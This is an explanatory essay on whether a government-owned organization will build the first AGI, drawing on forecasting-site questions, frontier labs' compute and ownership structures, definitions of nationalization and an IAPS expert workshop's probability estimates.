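# Will the First Artificial General Intelligence Be Built by a Nationalized Organization?

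## The question and the organizations trying to build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. The companies leading the effort to build it are private and mostly American. Governments have built other militarily important technologies themselves, such as nuclear weapons, so forecasters ask whether a government will own the organization that builds AGI first. Here, a nationalized organization is one that a government wholly or majority owns, whether the government founded it or took it over.

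Metaculus, a public website that pools its users' probabilities for future events into a single forecast, opened *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) on October 31 of that year and takes forecasts until the end of 2039. The answer depends on whether the group will be "part of a nationalized organization". On a plain reading, this means the government must own the researchers' employer, so government funding or government customers would not be enough.

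Metaculus user MaxR wrote a companion question, with the same opening words, on whether the group that builds the first AGI will be part of a university. Five days after the original question, Metaculus opened another on whether the group will be part of a government project. The answer to several of these questions could be yes for the same lab, since many universities are state-owned. The answers can also differ, because a government can run a project through contractors it does not own.

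### The tests for AGI

Nobody can score such a question without a test for AGI. Metaculus's main one comes from the forecaster Matthew Barnett. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set out four things that a single system must do, and Manifold, a prediction market, hosts a copy of the criteria:

- The system gets through a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges whose instructions are to ask hard questions and expose the machine. This is an "adversarial" form of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human.
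- With suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- On a large set of exam questions that the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled, it gets at least 75% right in every subject and averages at least 90% across all of them.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, counting only its first answer to each.

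The system has to be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress while it builds the car, so four specialist programs combined would not qualify. A direct demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of a committee of Barnett and two AI experts is enough to settle whether a system qualifies. The relevant date is the day a public talk, press release or paper first presents the system and its abilities.

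The model car test is the only one that requires a body. A company could have a system that does most of the world's desk work and still not meet Barnett's definition because the system lacks a good robot hand. So the official date of AGI might come some time after officials in Washington or Beijing have decided that AI is too important to leave to private companies, and ownership could change in between.

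### Who makes the models and who has the machines

Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), which concerns AI that changes society on a very large scale, sorts the candidates into for-profit, government, non-profit, university and open-source groups. Open-source volunteers have no single owner to nationalize, which leaves the other four types, with companies that non-profits control grouped with the non-profits.

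Companies make nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. The list includes models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. Companies produced 87 of the 95, companies and universities together produced five, academia alone produced one, and two came from other sources. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12, the Chinese company Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with seven.

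Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand, so the list is only a sample of the field. The "industry" label is also of limited use for the ownership question, because it describes what an organization does rather than who owns it. A state-owned company would presumably get the same label as Google.

The private sector also holds most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity grew 2.7-fold. The remaining 20% includes governments, universities and some sites shared by states and companies. Coverage varies by company and sector, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, but the group considers the overall distribution broadly representative.

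### Companies

Five frontier labs, the organizations that train the most capable models of their time, stand out for their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much each was using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centers. With a million H100-equivalents, a lab could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

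| Lab | Who owns or controls it | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit's control | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
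| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Growth is easiest to follow at OpenAI because it is the only one of the five that has published the electrical power of its data centers over time. That power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. After accounting for better chips, Epoch AI estimated that computing power grew about 17-fold. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is unclear how their parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

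OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. A government that took over either company would acquire its models, staff and contracts, but hardly any chips.

These labs have raised more money than any startups before them. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). By October its revenue was nearing $70 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026). A month later, Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) covered a further round.

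Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found in the prospectus that revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, 14 times that of the same period in 2025. Investors expected a valuation of $1.8 to $2 trillion. Anthropic has also committed to spending more than most governments would attempt. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts for computing power and equipment, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total closer to $800 billion.

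However, the five labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest likely run smaller developers' models, open models that anyone can download, recommendation systems, and AI for biology or robotics. This leaves an opening for a latecomer, including a state, with the money or legal power to redirect those chips.

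A state that wants its own lab would find the chips easier to get now than later, because the leading companies' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world total triples, and Anthropic is probably growing faster still. Epoch AI worked through a deliberately simple case in which the two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and keep growing a third faster than the total. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. This is not a prediction, since total spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and cannot keep multiplying unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

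Companies also outbid everyone else for staff. According to Epoch AI, when Meta decided to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg approached leading researchers in person with enormous pay offers. Public-sector pay scales can't match such offers.

### Non-profits and the companies they control

Charities are involved in building AGI mostly as owners. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and after a restructuring in 2025 the original charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It gave away about $41 million in grants that year.

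Control of OpenAI is already separate from ownership. According to Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, but only the foundation appoints the company's board. The foundation's independence in practice is open to doubt. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page, only two of the foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board.

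Anthropic's shareholders have unusually little power, although no charity sits above the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust, whose members have no financial stake, that elects a majority of the board. A single special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Anyone who buys Anthropic stock on the open market, including the US Treasury, would get a claim on profits but little control over the company.

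Few non-profits train their own models, and those that do are small. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had one entry in the AI Index's list for 2025. Its OLMo 3.1 Think matched Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The institute achieved this by carefully selecting and cleaning the training data. This is good evidence that an organization with a small budget can come close to matching what a rich lab has already done. So far, however, the labs that reach new capabilities first have been the ones with the most chips.

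For the nationalization question, none of these arrangements changes the present answer. A charity-controlled OpenAI is as private as Google.

### Universities

Universities used to be serious contenders. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early AI supercomputers. From 2014 to 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing each produced 26 notable models by the AI Index's count, compared with Google's 191.

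They fell behind mainly because the machines became so expensive. Epoch AI's study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, excerpted by Human Progress, found that the hardware cost and power needs of the leading machines doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, a 64-fold increase. A company can keep up as long as customers or investors pay for the next machine. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. A university has no product that brings in money on this scale, and no research grant grows as fast as the cost of the machines, so its share of computing shrinks with each doubling.

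A shortage of young researchers seems a less likely cause, at least lately. According to a summary of the AI Index, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia rather than industry, reversing the earlier pattern. But their departments cannot give them computers as large as those used to build frontier models.

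Public universities still make models. The index credits every institution that took part in making a model, and for 2025 it lists four for Tsinghua, three for the University of Illinois, and one each for the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and a Shenzhen institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Since only one notable model that year was purely academic, most of these must have been joint work, largely with companies. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, instead used a public supercomputer to train an open language model called Apertus in 2025. Such models are useful to researchers, who can inspect every part of them, but none is close to the most capable models. If academics help build the first AGI, they will probably do so as a company's partners or after leaving to work for one.

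### Governments

Governments have the weakest record in building AI models. The AI Index's chart has no category for them, so any model a state laboratory produced in 2025 would most likely be one of the two listed under "other". Governments have done better with supercomputers. Summit, which belongs to the US government, was among the leading supercomputers of its day. The AI Index's summary also reports rising state investment in AI supercomputers, and many of the largest planned projects are joint ventures, such as a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that American companies will help operate.

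Governments, unlike universities, have money on the right scale. OpenAI's computing bill is $50 billion a year, which would be a large but possible expense for the United States or China. Governments would have more trouble getting chips that companies have already reserved under long contracts and hiring people who have trained a model of this size. Nearly all of those people presumably work at the companies that produce nearly all such models.

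So the answer to Metaculus's question would be no if one of the five leading labs reached AGI tomorrow. It would be yes if the United States government took over a leading lab before it reached AGI, if a state built its own lab that overtook the companies, or if a developer that already belongs to a foreign government, perhaps in China or the Gulf, got there first. A takeover could come as late as the final months, because the state would inherit a project that already works. A new state lab would have to start years earlier and catch up with companies whose computing power grows about fourfold a year.

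## What counts as "nationalized" and what counts as "first"

A government can own an AI lab, decide whether training goes ahead, hold the finished model, or decide who else may use it. It can have any one of these powers while a company keeps the rest. People often call all of these arrangements "nationalization", but the word can obscure as much as it clarifies, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026).

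Ownership is distinct from control, because owners often leave decisions to others. The United Nations treats the two as different concepts in its draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the rulebook countries follow when compiling economic statistics. Control means the ability to set a company's general policy, including its main financial and operating decisions. Some shares carry no votes, so a ministry could own most of an AI lab and have no say over its training runs.

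A government can also hold power over release alone, without owning the lab. In 2026, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. According to The Cairo Review, the White House, intelligence agencies, Anthropic and its cloud providers improvised the decision together, and Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm. A lab that rents its chips may therefore have to share power over release with its cloud provider as well as with the state.

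A government that only uses a model has less control over it than one that holds it. News reports in June 2026 described the National Security Agency using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An executive order also set up a voluntary 30-day arrangement for labs to let the government examine models before release. If a company can withdraw this kind of access, it still holds the model, and the government is only a customer with special access.

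### The IAPS definitions

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, needed definitions that forecasters could put numbers on. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), it calls a project government-led only if the US government does both of the following:

- It decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
- It acquires the finished model, and so can decide how, or whether, to use it.

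The government has enough control if it has formal authority to start and stop the work, even if a company carries it out and officials don't choose the training data or settings. The company may keep a copy of the model, but the government must be free to use its own copy as it sees fit.

IAPS gives two examples of projects that fail the test. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and the president can halt the run over safety or security worries but never does. The company trains and deploys its model. The government has power over training but never acquires the model, so the project is private. In the second, the government has no part in training, but a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain abilities, such as militarily important ones. The government gets the model but could not have started or stopped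 the work, so this project is also private.

However, IAPS adds that a combination of these arrangements could pass, so "government-led" is easier to satisfy than it sounds. A project might qualify because one law let the president halt training and another required the company to provide a copy, even if the government had not bought a share or signed a contract. The company could still have thought of the project, paid for it and sold the results to everyone else.

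IAPS defines a "government lab" as one in which a government agency owns a majority stake or officials make up most of the management or the board. A privately owned lab could therefore count if officials made up most of its board.

IAPS sorts government-led projects into five forms. In the first, a government lab does the whole project. In the second, a private lab starts the project and a government lab finishes it, and IAPS calls only this form "nationalization". In the third and fourth, a private lab does the work, either under a contract it signed willingly or under legal compulsion. The fifth is a consortium, which is any project with two or more labs, whoever owns them.

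IAPS defines "nationalization" much more narrowly than everyday usage does. If the US government bought OpenAI before starting the training run that led to AGI, IAPS would classify the project under government labs. If the government merged OpenAI and Anthropic into one state company, IAPS would call the result a consortium. The 4% that the IAPS workshop gave to nationalization therefore excludes several ways a state could own the lab that first builds AGI.

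Including nationalized projects also loosens the condition about starting and stopping. A company decided to start such a project, so the government can only have decided whether to continue it, and IAPS evidently considers this enough.

### Hard cases

IAPS wrote its definitions for the United States, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a definition meant for companies anywhere. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) defines a company as state-owned if the state owns or controls it. Control usually means a majority of the votes, but it can also come from the power to appoint most of the board or the chief executive. Genuine regulation normally does not count as control. The OECD and UN rules are useful because they cover many arrangements between full state ownership and none.

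Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory belongs to the US Department of Energy, but a private partner runs it. IAPS counts it as a government lab, just like the Naval Research Laboratory, which the Navy both owns and operates. Livermore is harder to classify under the wording of Metaculus's question, because the staff of such a laboratory usually work for the operator. If the classification depends on who owns the researchers' employer, an AGI built at Livermore would count as private. This seems wrong, because the government owns the laboratory and can replace the operator. The sensible choice is to treat the laboratory, rather than its operator, as the organization.

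A private firm that works entirely under government contract is in the opposite position, because its owners are private but the government directs its work. Under the United Nations draft, statisticians should treat a company as government-controlled if it sells everything to the government and the government's influence prevents it from choosing private customers. A company with even a few private customers usually counts as independent. An AI lab that dropped its other customers under government pressure could therefore enter the public sector of the national accounts without the state owning any shares. IAPS would call the lab a private contractor, and the project would be government-led if the contract gave the government both the finished model and the power to start and stop training. OpenAI and Anthropic now have far too many private customers to fit this description.

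A small public stake in an AI lab, an idea in which President Trump showed interest in June 2026, would not amount to nationalization. Under the UN draft, a company has "some influence" over another when it holds between 10% and 50% of the votes, so a 5% state shareholding falls below even that range. The OECD would need other evidence of control, such as an agreement with the other shareholders. At OpenAI, even a much larger stake might not bring control, because only the foundation appoints the company's board.

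Special voting rights can give a government control of a company even if it owns only a small stake. Governments that privatize a company sometimes keep a "golden share", which lets them block certain decisions, such as the sale of important assets. Both the OECD and the UN judge control by what the share allows. A veto over the sale of a data center would not amount to control, but a right to choose most of the board would. It is easy to imagine a government holding such a right at an AI lab, since Anthropic's co-founders already hold a special voting share.

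Golden shares that take effect only in an emergency are harder to classify. Under the UN draft, a company moves into the public sector once circumstances arise that let the government set its general policy. But statisticians following the draft are also supposed to judge by normal conditions, leaving aside wars, civil disorder and natural disasters. The last months before AGI might well be the emergency for which a government had reserved its powers. Careful statisticians could then disagree about whether the lab was public when it built AGI.

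Finally, IAPS does not count a case in which the government seizes a lab the day after its researchers complete AGI, because a private project had already built the system. This exclusion matters because three of the eleven workshop participants argued that Washington was more likely to acquire a system after someone had built it and its importance was plain. Two made a similar point about nationalization, and noted that officials may not realize which training run is about to succeed. So the United States could nationalize the lab that built the first AGI, and the answer to the forecasting question would still be no.

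The exact completion date can also be hard to establish. IAPS defines a project as starting with the training run and continuing through later improvements until the system reaches the required level. If a model has finished its main training but needs another month of work to reach that level, a government that took over during that month would have nationalized the project in time.

### What "first" depends on

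Whether a government has time to act depends partly on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Instead of AGI, IAPS asked its participants about AIR-10, a system that makes leading AI research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of models. In an ideal test, some teams would work for ten weeks without any AI made after 2022, while others would work for one week with the new system. Judges would rate the results without knowing which teams had used the new system. If nobody ever ran this test, which IAPS thought possible, a panel of experts would decide whether a system qualified.

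A system could pass that test while being unable to assemble Barnett's model car. Several participants also thought the government might care more about later milestones, closer to AI that far surpasses people. A company could therefore reach AIR-10, alarm the government and lose its independence. Its former staff, now state employees, could then build the first system that meets Barnett's definition. The IAPS question would resolve as private and the Metaculus question as nationalized.

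Metaculus has separate questions on when a "weakly general" AI system will arrive and when a system will pass Barnett's harder tests. In October 2026, the median forecasts were September 2027 and November 2030. The later threshold gives a government more chances to intervene, because the three years between those dates include a US presidential election and would give Congress time to pass a law.

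Secrecy could also change which organization counts as first. Metaculus dates AGI from its public announcement, so a system in a classified laboratory would not count until officials revealed it. A state project has obvious reasons to stay quiet, and it could build AGI a year before any company and still be recorded as second. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* is also about who announces it first. If nobody has reached human-level AGI by 2030, that market pays out on whoever has made the most progress.

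A private lab could also keep an AGI secret. If it finished the system in March, the government seized the lab in April and the public learned of the system in May, the lab would be private when the system was finished but state-owned when it was announced. Metaculus's question about a nationalized organization has no stated rule for which date counts. The completion date is the better choice because ownership in May doesn't show who was able to build the system.

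Public declarations can also mislead, because a government may announce AGI that a nationalized organization didn't build. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* covered declarations up to July 31, 2026. It would have resolved as yes if a government had announced AGI by any organization based in its country, so a US president's announcement that an American company had built AGI would have counted.

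The answer can also depend on whether ownership is judged at the start of a project or at its end. A lab nationalized during training would count as private at the start and nationalized at the end. IAPS uses the end, which can give a government a great deal of credit for little work. If a government bought a company a week before the last training run, the AGI would count as built by a nationalized organization, even though the company's staff had spent years on the methods, earlier models and data.

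### Whether a private company has already built AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Declaring AGI no longer has contractual consequences for OpenAI, so a declaration is weak evidence that the company has built it.

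Three days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also found Huang's statement closer to marketing than measurement, but fairly objected that several of the ten tasks Marcus now asks of an AGI look more like tests of superintelligence. Critics can always say that AGI has not arrived if they keep raising the requirements.

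The evidence for Astra is much better than the declarations. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The most relevant result may be on ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it took fewer actions than the median person in the comparison group. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that counting actions, unlike counting completed levels, shows how much experience a system needs before it understands an environment. But ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

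The evidence from mathematics is more striking. An unreleased OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra helped check the proof. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) calls this result even more astonishing in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. Very few people could have contributed to either result. But AGI requires broad ability, and OpenAI reported lower scores for Astra on practical work, such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer.

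Some definitions of AGI were met well before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good (Musser 2026, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*). On this view, private companies built the first AGI years ago.

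*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a higher bar by requiring the range and skill of a well-educated adult across ten areas of thinking, such as reasoning, memory and perception. These areas come from a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. Those scores are out of date, since GPT-5 came out more than a year before Astra, but they show that a model can be excellent at knowledge and reasoning and still fail a test of breadth.

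Other researchers care about how a system learns. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent machine should be far more compact than today's models and learn from much less text. This is a reasonable scientific goal, but it has little to do with whether governments will want to own the machine, because a model that can find software flaws is just as useful to a spy agency even if it needed the whole internet to learn how.

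AI has not yet met definitions that include physical tasks. In the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon be able to "grease a car", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Barnett's model car is a similar physical test. A definition that required AI to take over all paid work would be stricter still, because it would include nursing and plumbing.

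The systems of late 2026 are close enough to AGI, if it is defined by intellectual work alone, that reasonable people disagree about whether they meet the definition. Barnett's physical test keeps Metaculus's question open, though.

 Every definition that someone can plausibly call satisfied today leads to the same winner, a private company.

This affects how to read any forecast about ownership. If a forecaster gives state ownership a 20% chance assuming AGI is still to come, but also sees a 25% chance that later judges will date AGI to 2026 or earlier, the overall probability of state ownership falls to 15%.

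### A narrow and a broad reading

From here on, the narrow reading of the question is that, when the first AGI is completed, a government owns all or most of the organization that built it. The broad reading is that the project is government-led in the IAPS sense, whichever government leads it and whoever owns the lab. Secret systems count under both readings, although nobody could score them until they became known.

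| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned national laboratory with a private operator | Yes | Yes, if the government controls starting and stopping and gets the model |
| Private firm working wholly under state contract | No | Yes, if the contract gives the government both powers |
| Firm with a 5% state shareholder | No | No, unless the government has both powers by other means |
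| Firm with a minority state share and special voting rights | No | Yes, if those rights bring both powers |
| Private lab that the state takes over halfway through training | Yes | Yes |
| Private lab that the state seizes the day after AGI is complete | No | No, unless the government already had both powers |

A government that owns a project can usually direct its training and obtain the model, so most projects that meet the narrow reading also meet the broad one. The exception is a state-owned company or public university whose managers make training decisions on their own and never hand the model to the government. This matters little in the United States, where the leading labs are private, but it could matter in countries where the state owns large commercial companies.

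## What forecasters have said

In December 2024, the median forecast among 69 Metaculus forecasters was a 12% chance that the group behind the first AGI will belong to a nationalized organization. The mean was 14.3%, so a few forecasters were probably well above the rest. On companion questions in late 2024, 90 forecasters gave a government project a 10% chance, with a range of 6% to 15%, and 92 forecasters gave a university a median chance of 4%.

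These forecasts hardly changed over two years of news. By the second half of 2026, Metaculus gave an 11% chance that a government project would build the first AGI, based on 97 forecasters. The forecast for a for-profit corporation was 87%, down from 89%, based on 129 forecasters.

In a newer Metaculus question, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), the first 61 forecasters gave Google's parent company Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, which leaves 26% for everyone else. The figures for these three may include cases where a government takes the company over, because a nationalized OpenAI might still count as OpenAI.

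Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a government or coalition of governments a 9% chance of being the first to reveal human-level AGI. They gave universities, non-profits and independent researchers a combined 0.7%. The government option excludes publicly funded work done mainly by a private company, so it is close to the narrow reading of the question. But the market can pay out even if no one has built AGI, so the odds partly reflect who traders expect to be ahead in 2029, which favors private companies.

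### Why the Metaculus figures are hard to use

The forecasts of 12% for a nationalized organization and 10% for a government project are hard to reconcile. AGI built by a state-owned lab would almost always come from a government project, but a government project can also rely on private contractors. The probability of a government project should therefore be the higher of the two.

The two figures probably differ because different people forecast on each question. The two-point gap is small, given that individual forecasts on the same question commonly range from 6% to 15%. Someone could defend both figures by arguing that a state-owned company with ordinary customers, or a public university, might build AGI outside a government project. But this would have to be more likely than a private contractor building AGI for a government, which seems doubtful.

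The other forecasts aren't very consistent with each other either. In late 2024, the forecasts for a for-profit corporation, a government project, a non-profit and a university added up to 113%. Some overlap is legitimate, since OpenAI is a company controlled by a non-profit. But the 89% for a for-profit corporation left only 11% for every other kind of organization, while the forecasts for a nationalized organization, a non-profit and a university added up to 26%. Metaculus doesn't require forecasts on separate questions to be consistent. The probabilities in Manifold's market, where traders choose among competing options, add up to about 101%.

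Forecasters also have little reason to fix such errors. The government-project question is open until the end of 2039 and is scheduled to resolve on December 31, 2099. AGI could settle it much sooner, but a forecaster who entered 10% in 2021 and never updated it has lost nothing so far. On the question about individual developers, one of Metaculus' scores depends on the forecast that stood on August 11, 2025, four days after the question opened, so later revisions don't affect that score.

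The small number of forecasters is another weakness. About 1,900 people have forecast when AGI as Barnett defines it will arrive, but the government-project question gained only seven forecasters between late 2024 and the second half of 2026. Its forecast stayed at 10% or 11% through those two eventful years, and it is hard to tell whether forecasters reconsidered their estimates and kept them or never updated their old guesses.

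If a government seizes the first AGI, the world may be changing so fast that nobody cares about rankings on a forecasting site. Forecasters who expect this have less reason to work hard on predicting that outcome.

### Markets on a government takeover

Several markets concern a government takeover of an AI company, whether or not it has built AGI. Their nearer deadlines make them more useful, but their wording varies widely.

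Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any US AI company or project, while Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* covers only OpenAI. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* accepts either ownership or control of a leading lab, and its *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate options for "hard" and "soft" nationalization. Kalshi, a real-money exchange, has a contract on "operational control" of any private AI company or project. The data sites Octagon AI and PredictMarketCap track this contract.

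| Event | Source and date | Participation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government controls any US AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 111 forecasters | 23% |
| US government controls OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | Manifold, February 2026 | 88 traders | 21% |
| US nationalizes a major AI organization before 2029 | Manifold, September 2025 | 9 traders | 23% |
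| "Hard" nationalization of any frontier AI company by 2030 | Manifold, September 2025 | 9 traders | 47% |
| "Soft" nationalization of any frontier AI company by 2030 | Manifold, September 2025 | 9 traders | 78% |
| US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi, via Octagon AI, April 2026 | 419 contracts | 40% |

The OpenAI market has the most detailed rules, and they require much less than government ownership. It would resolve to yes if officials made up a majority of OpenAI's board, if the government consistently pressured its chief executive into major decisions, if an agency copied its models without permission, or if the company were forced to shut down. A 21% chance that any of these happens is compatible with a very small chance that the government will own OpenAI when it builds AGI.

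Prices on these markets also react strongly to essays and changes in mood. The OpenAI market jumped 15 points around the time that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In it he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The price on Manifold was still 37% that November but had fallen to 21% by February 2026.

In early 2025, related markets on Manifold gave a 42% chance that a top US lab would be nationalized by 2030, and a 45% chance that the United States or Britain would nationalize a frontier lab by 2035. The gap should be larger than three points, because the second market covers five more years and a second country. A third market gave a 31% chance that OpenAI would be either nationalized or subject to an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national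 defense.

Real-money trading has not fixed the problem, because so little money has been traded. Only 419 Kalshi contracts have ever changed hands, which at 40 cents each would have cost buyers about $170. The contract was at 37% on March 18, 2026. A month later it fell nine points in a day and regained them two days afterwards, and Octagon AI could find no news to explain the moves.

Modest potential returns help explain the low stakes. In April 2026, a trader who thought the true chance was 20% could have bought a "no" contract for 62 cents, with an expected payout of 80 cents by January 2030. That is a return of about 7% a year before interest and fees, roughly what a stock index fund might earn, even if the trader had correctly spotted an error of 20 percentage points.

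Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* quotes a related argument by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, that informed traders can profit only if someone else is willing to lose. He suggests that the losers are people with bad opinions, people who pay to learn what a market will reveal, and people who use the market as insurance. An OpenAI investor who feared a seizure might sensibly overpay for "yes" contracts, which would push the price above the true probability. But $170 of contracts is too little to insure a trillion-dollar company, so people with bad opinions are the likelier source of error here.

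Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) had the fewest forecasters. Its 75% forecast for "soft" nationalization came from three people, and it still had only three forecasters in June 2026. Forecasts from so few people deserve no weight, but the 23% forecast from 111 people is somewhat useful as an estimate of the chance of fairly dramatic government intervention before 2029.

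### How the IAPS workshop worked

The most careful forecast comes from the IAPS workshop. Its organizers wanted both skilled forecasters and people who knew the US government. They drew up a list of 82 names from relevant publications, think tanks, former officials and their own networks, then invited 26 people, of whom 11 attended. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy who had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

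The three-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method for collecting expert judgments in rounds. Delphi is meant to produce a consensus, but in IDEA participants can keep disagreeing, and their answers are averaged at the end.

After some training in forecasting, participants wrote down their own probabilities and reasons without seeing anyone else's. The organizers then revealed everyone's answers under pseudonyms and presented data on who had led past American inventions. A facilitator from RAND, a research organization, ran a discussion of the disagreements, and participants then gave their final probabilities.

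For the main question, participants assumed that AIR-10, the system that makes leading AI research teams ten times faster, is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. They then estimated the probability that a US government-led project builds and acquires it. They did not have to consider whether AIR-10 will arrive by 2035 or whether the United States will develop it first.

### What the workshop found

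The average answer was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The organizers also asked participants for a 90% interval for the answer an ideal forecaster with all available information would give. The average interval ran from 11% to 61%.

Participants split the 34% among the five forms of government-led project:

| Form | Probability | Would the state own the lab? |
|---|---|---|
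| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% | Depends on how it is set up |
| One private contractor | 9% | No |
| Government lab from start to finish | 4% | Usually |
| Nationalization during the project | 4% | Usually |
| Legal compulsion of one private lab | 3% | No |

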